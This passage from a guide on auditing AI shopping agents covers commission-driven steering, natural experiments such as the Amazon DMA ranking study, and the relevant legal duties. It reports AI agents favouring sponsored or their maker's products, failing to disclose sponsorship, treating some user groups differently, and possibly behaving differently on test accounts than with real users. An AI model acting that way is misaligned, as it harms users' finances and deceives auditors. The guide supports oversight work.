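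This is good evidence that brokers' pay influenced what their clients bought, but it doesn't come from an experiment. A fund company might have raised its payments to brokers just as it began advertising, and the advertising might have attracted the money. Companies with weak funds might also have had to pay more to sell them, which would explain the poor performance but wouldn't excuse the brokers. *The Effect of Advisors' Incentives* treats correlations between pay and investment as especially hard to interpret in aggregate data, and instead uses a Spanish investment firm's internal records of each client's holdings in each fund. An auditor with records of individual purchases can similarly follow the same users as commissions change.

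### Before and after a change in terms

If the agent's choices shift on the day a commission ends, a change in product quality is unlikely to be the reason, because quality usually changes slowly.

Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, used this reasoning to study a change in the law. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) forbids designated "gatekeeper" companies to rank their own products more favourably than similar products from others. The European Commission designated Amazon on September 6, 2023. Waldfogel collected 8.2 million listings from weekly searches for 100 terms on 22 national Amazon sites, from mid-2023 to March 2024, and estimated:

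rank = characteristics + α × Amazon + ψ × Amazon × after + search + error

"Amazon" is 1 for Amazon's own brands, and "after" is 1 after Amazon's designation. The search term limits the comparison to products in the same set of results. The estimate of α was −31.9, so before the designation Amazon's brands appeared about 32 places higher than products with similar prices, ratings and delivery. The estimate of ψ was 10.6, so about a third of that advantage disappeared afterwards.

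The initial 32 places could reflect favouritism or some appeal not recorded in the data. The sudden fall is harder to explain by a change in appeal. Other major brands kept their positions, so it was not a general reshuffle.

The cause of the fall is less clear. It came roughly two months after the designation, and it was about as large outside the EU, where the DMA does not apply. Amazon may have changed one ranking system for the whole world, or it may have been responding to a lawsuit that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed the same September. In a December 2024 version of the paper, Waldfogel concludes that the change was not a targeted response to regulatory pressure in the EU and the US. An auditor who had looked only at European sites would have been much too confident that the law caused the fall.

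Most of the change also came from which products appeared in the results. When Waldfogel followed the same product in the same search, Amazon's brands fell by only about two places, while their share of all listings fell by about a third. If Amazon had stopped selling some of its prominent products that autumn, the data might look much the same.

The auditor should compare the agent's purchases from the shop that stopped paying commissions with its purchases from shops whose terms stayed the same. The evidence is much stronger if the agent returns to the shop when it starts paying commissions again. The auditor should also find out why the terms changed, because a shop may stop paying commissions when it runs short of stock, and its sales would have fallen anyway.

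### Preferences learned in training

A model may favor a brand because of its training data. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) tests for this by swapping the source names on items that satisfy the user's request equally well, while leaving their content unchanged. If the agent's choice changes with the names, the items' quality does not explain the preference. The auditor can then assign commissions at random, as Wu and colleagues did with airlines, to test whether they also affect the choice.

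Retraining may not remove a learned preference. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) substituted one retailer's name for another to see how a model's relevance ratings changed. The model favoured one retailer, and retraining it after randomly removing half of that retailer's examples made no meaningful difference. Removing half of the retailer's "good" and "fair" examples instead lowered its rank, though differences between retailers remained. So the preference depended on how favourable the examples were, not just their number.

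A model may also favour the company that made it. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (2026) examined whether models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do this when users ask which AI model to use for coding, mathematics and other tasks. Testing several makers' models at once allows each to serve as a control for the others. An invented example with three makers shows how:

| | Recommends maker A | Recommends maker B | Recommends maker C |
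|---|---|---|---|
| A's model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| B's model | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| C's model | 41% | 29% | 30% |

Each model recommends its own maker more often than the other two models do, by about 10 percentage points for A's model and about 13 and 11 points for the others. Fame or good products may explain why every model recommends A often, but they don't explain these gaps, because they should affect all three models alike.

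The same comparison would work for generated code. If a user asks for a program that translates customers' emails, the agent must choose a translation service, and the user may pay for that service every month without reading the code. The auditor can give the same task to agents from several makers and record which paid services their programs use.

Another approach is to change whom the agent works for. According to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Wadi and Ma did this with a shopping agent in *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026). The subtitle of their paper reports that role assignment induces sponsorship bias. A model's shopping skills and brand preferences are the same whichever side it is on, so they can't explain a bias that changes with the role. The result is evidence of how models respond to a role, but it doesn't show which roles operators give them.

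If the agent's role makes no difference to its choices, the agent may still be biased. Its model may rate the operator's products as best in any role, like the advisers who bought expensive funds for themselves.

### Steering that a clean result can miss

An audit that finds no steering has cleared the agent only for the options, users and conditions it tested.

**Options never shown.** An agent can choose perfectly from a list that leaves out the best product. An auditor can inspect a shop's shelves or a search engine's rankings, but *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) points out that a language model can make up its own shortlist, with no inventory to inspect. The auditor therefore needs an independent list of eligible offers, and should report how often the best of them reached the agent's shortlist. In a simulated shop, the auditor can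 add an excellent product that pays no commission, then repeat the request with a commission added. If the agent finds the product in 60% of runs without the commission and 90% with it, the steering happens during the search. An agent can also hide steering by leaving out questions.

**Groups not sampled.** A random sample can miss a small group, and even when a bias is common, the result depends on which customers the audit tests. DeepSeek-R1's rate of recommending the expensive sponsored flight was 62 percentage points higher for users who seemed privileged than for those who seemed disadvantaged. An auditor who posed only as a student on a tight budget would have seen that recommendation much less often than one who posed as a surgeon. In addition to sampling the groups it has named in advance, an audit can use part of its budget for requests drawn from real users' records, which may include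 kinds of customer the auditor did not think of.

**Losses within the margin.** An operator that knows the audit will tolerate an average overpayment of 1% could steer users into overpaying by up to 0.9% on average. The auditor can make this riskier by keeping the limit secret or changing it between audits. To prove that it did not choose the limit to suit the result, the auditor can deposit it with a third party before collecting data. But an honest operator can reasonably object to failing a standard it was never told about, so it may be fairer to publish the limit and keep the choice of products and dates secret. Either way, the auditor should publish the estimated loss as well as the verdict, so that readers can see when a loss is just under the limit.

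**Different treatment of test traffic.** Test accounts are often new, have no purchase history and send unusually tidy requests, so an operator could recognise them and suspend its commercial rules. An agent may also treat test accounts differently for innocent reasons. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) notes that agents have persistent memory and can compare prices with what they have learned about a user's willingness to pay, but a new account gives them nothing to remember. According to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), most research on AI shopping advice uses the researchers' own questions and a direct connection to the model rather than the app that consumers see. Pouryousef and colleagues found that wording also matters, with tools returning substantially different advertisements when a query on the same topic expressed an intention to buy.

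Unannounced tests help, but the best check is to compare them with real users' purchases. Suppose 1,390 purchases from test accounts show an average overpayment of 0.2%, and 1,390 from volunteers show 1.4%. With a standard deviation of 15%, the difference of 1.2 percentage points has a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 2.3. That difference is suspicious, but the volunteers may have bought things that are harder to price. The auditor can settle this by sending copies of the volunteers' requests from test accounts at the same time. If only the volunteers overpay, the agent is treating the accounts differently, and the auditor can look for the reason in their histories, settings and locations.

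### What the law requires an auditor to prove

No general rule in the United States requires a shopping agent to put its user first. Owens and Law want operators to owe users the same duties as human agents owe their clients, and Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, draws on the law of agency to analyse the problems that AI agents create. For now, an auditor has to rely on narrower duties:

| Duty | Who owes it | What the regulator must show | Proof of harm? |
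|---|---|---|---|
| Fiduciary duty | US investment advisers | The adviser failed to serve the client's interest or to disclose a conflict properly | No |
| Regulation Best Interest | US brokers who recommend investments to ordinary customers | The broker put its own interest first or broke the rule's duties on care, disclosure or conflicts | No |
| FTC Act, deception | Most US businesses | A claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice | No |
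| FTC Act, unfairness | Most US businesses | Substantial injury, actual or likely, that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh | Yes, or likely harm |
| DMA, Article 6(5) | Designated gatekeepers in the EU | The company ranked its own products above similar ones from others | No |

Customers who want compensation generally have to show a loss, even where a regulator does not have to. The auditor's estimate in euros or dollars is therefore useful under all of these rules, but under most of them it does not decide whether the company broke the law.

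Under Regulation Best Interest, whether a recommendation complies depends on what the broker could have known when making it. A fee comparison from the day of purchase is therefore better evidence of a violation than a bad year in the market. The rule may not apply when a customer's own agent picks the shares, because the broker probably hasn't recommended anything. Whether the agent's operator counts as an investment adviser depends on what it does and how it earns money. In 2023, the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology, but withdrew it in June 2025.

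Whether an agent deceived a user depends more on what it told them than on how much they lost. Wu and colleagues note that a company may break the FTC Act by presenting a ranking as objective when it depends on payment. In their experiment, Claude 4.5 Opus was one of the models least likely to recommend the expensive sponsored flight, but it failed to disclose sponsorship 98% of the time. Such an agent might cost users little and still create a legal problem. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires platforms to label each advertisement, name whoever is behind it and explain why the user sees it. When an advertisement comes from an outside tool, the label reaches the user only if the model passes it on, so the auditor should record both what the agent received and what it told the user.

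The DMA's ranking rule is the closest match for a test of favouritism, and its definition of ranking includes virtual assistants and cases where the user sees only one result. Haupt argues that a precise version of the rule can apply to AI agents. But the ban on self-preferencing concerns the gatekeeper's own products, so an agent that promotes an unrelated company for a commission may not breach it. Disputes will often be about whether two products are "similar". Amazon maintained in its March 2024 compliance report that its ranking models do not consider whether a product is Amazon's own. Copenhagen Economics' *Playing Favourites?* (2026) reports that the Commission has fined Google under the DMA over parts of its search results page's design.

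A breach of the DMA does not prove that users were worse off, and ending favouritism does not always help them. In *Gatekeepers and Self-Preferencing*, Decarolis and Li studied a French case in which Google agreed to share advertising auction data equally with rival services. Afterwards, publishers' revenue and the number of advertisers fell compared with a control group. They estimate that total welfare declined, because advertisers got much more value from publishers that used Google's technology. Shopping is a very different market, so ending favouritism might not have the same effect there.

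### What the audit report must state

1. **What the auditor tested.** The agent's version and settings if known, the dates, the shops or brokers, and the kinds of user and request.
2. **How the auditor defined the loss.** The baseline, the rules for eligible offers, and any assumptions about users' tastes.
3. **Which options were favoured.** Who earns money from them, how much, and whether the auditor knows this from a document or only suspects it.
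4. **The size of the loss.** The average in money and as a percentage, with its interval, the largest individual losses, and the share of purchases for which the auditor could calculate a loss at all.
5. **The rules set in advance.** The sample size, the limit for tolerable steering, the number of comparisons and looks at the data, and every later change to the plan.
6. **The results of the controls.** The loss on products that pay nobody, and the differences between duplicate accounts.
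7. **The status of each rival explanation.** Which test ruled it out, or why it remains possible. "Users overpaid by 1.7% more when a commission was available" is a different finding from "the commission caused users to overpay by 1.7%".
8. **What the audit could have missed.** Shops that blocked the agent, options the auditor could not see, and groups with too few purchases.
9. **The operator's role.** Whether it knew about the test, supplied any of the data, paid for the audit or could edit the report.
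10. **Any legal conclusion.** The specific duty, whether it applies to this operator, and which of its requirements the evidence meets.
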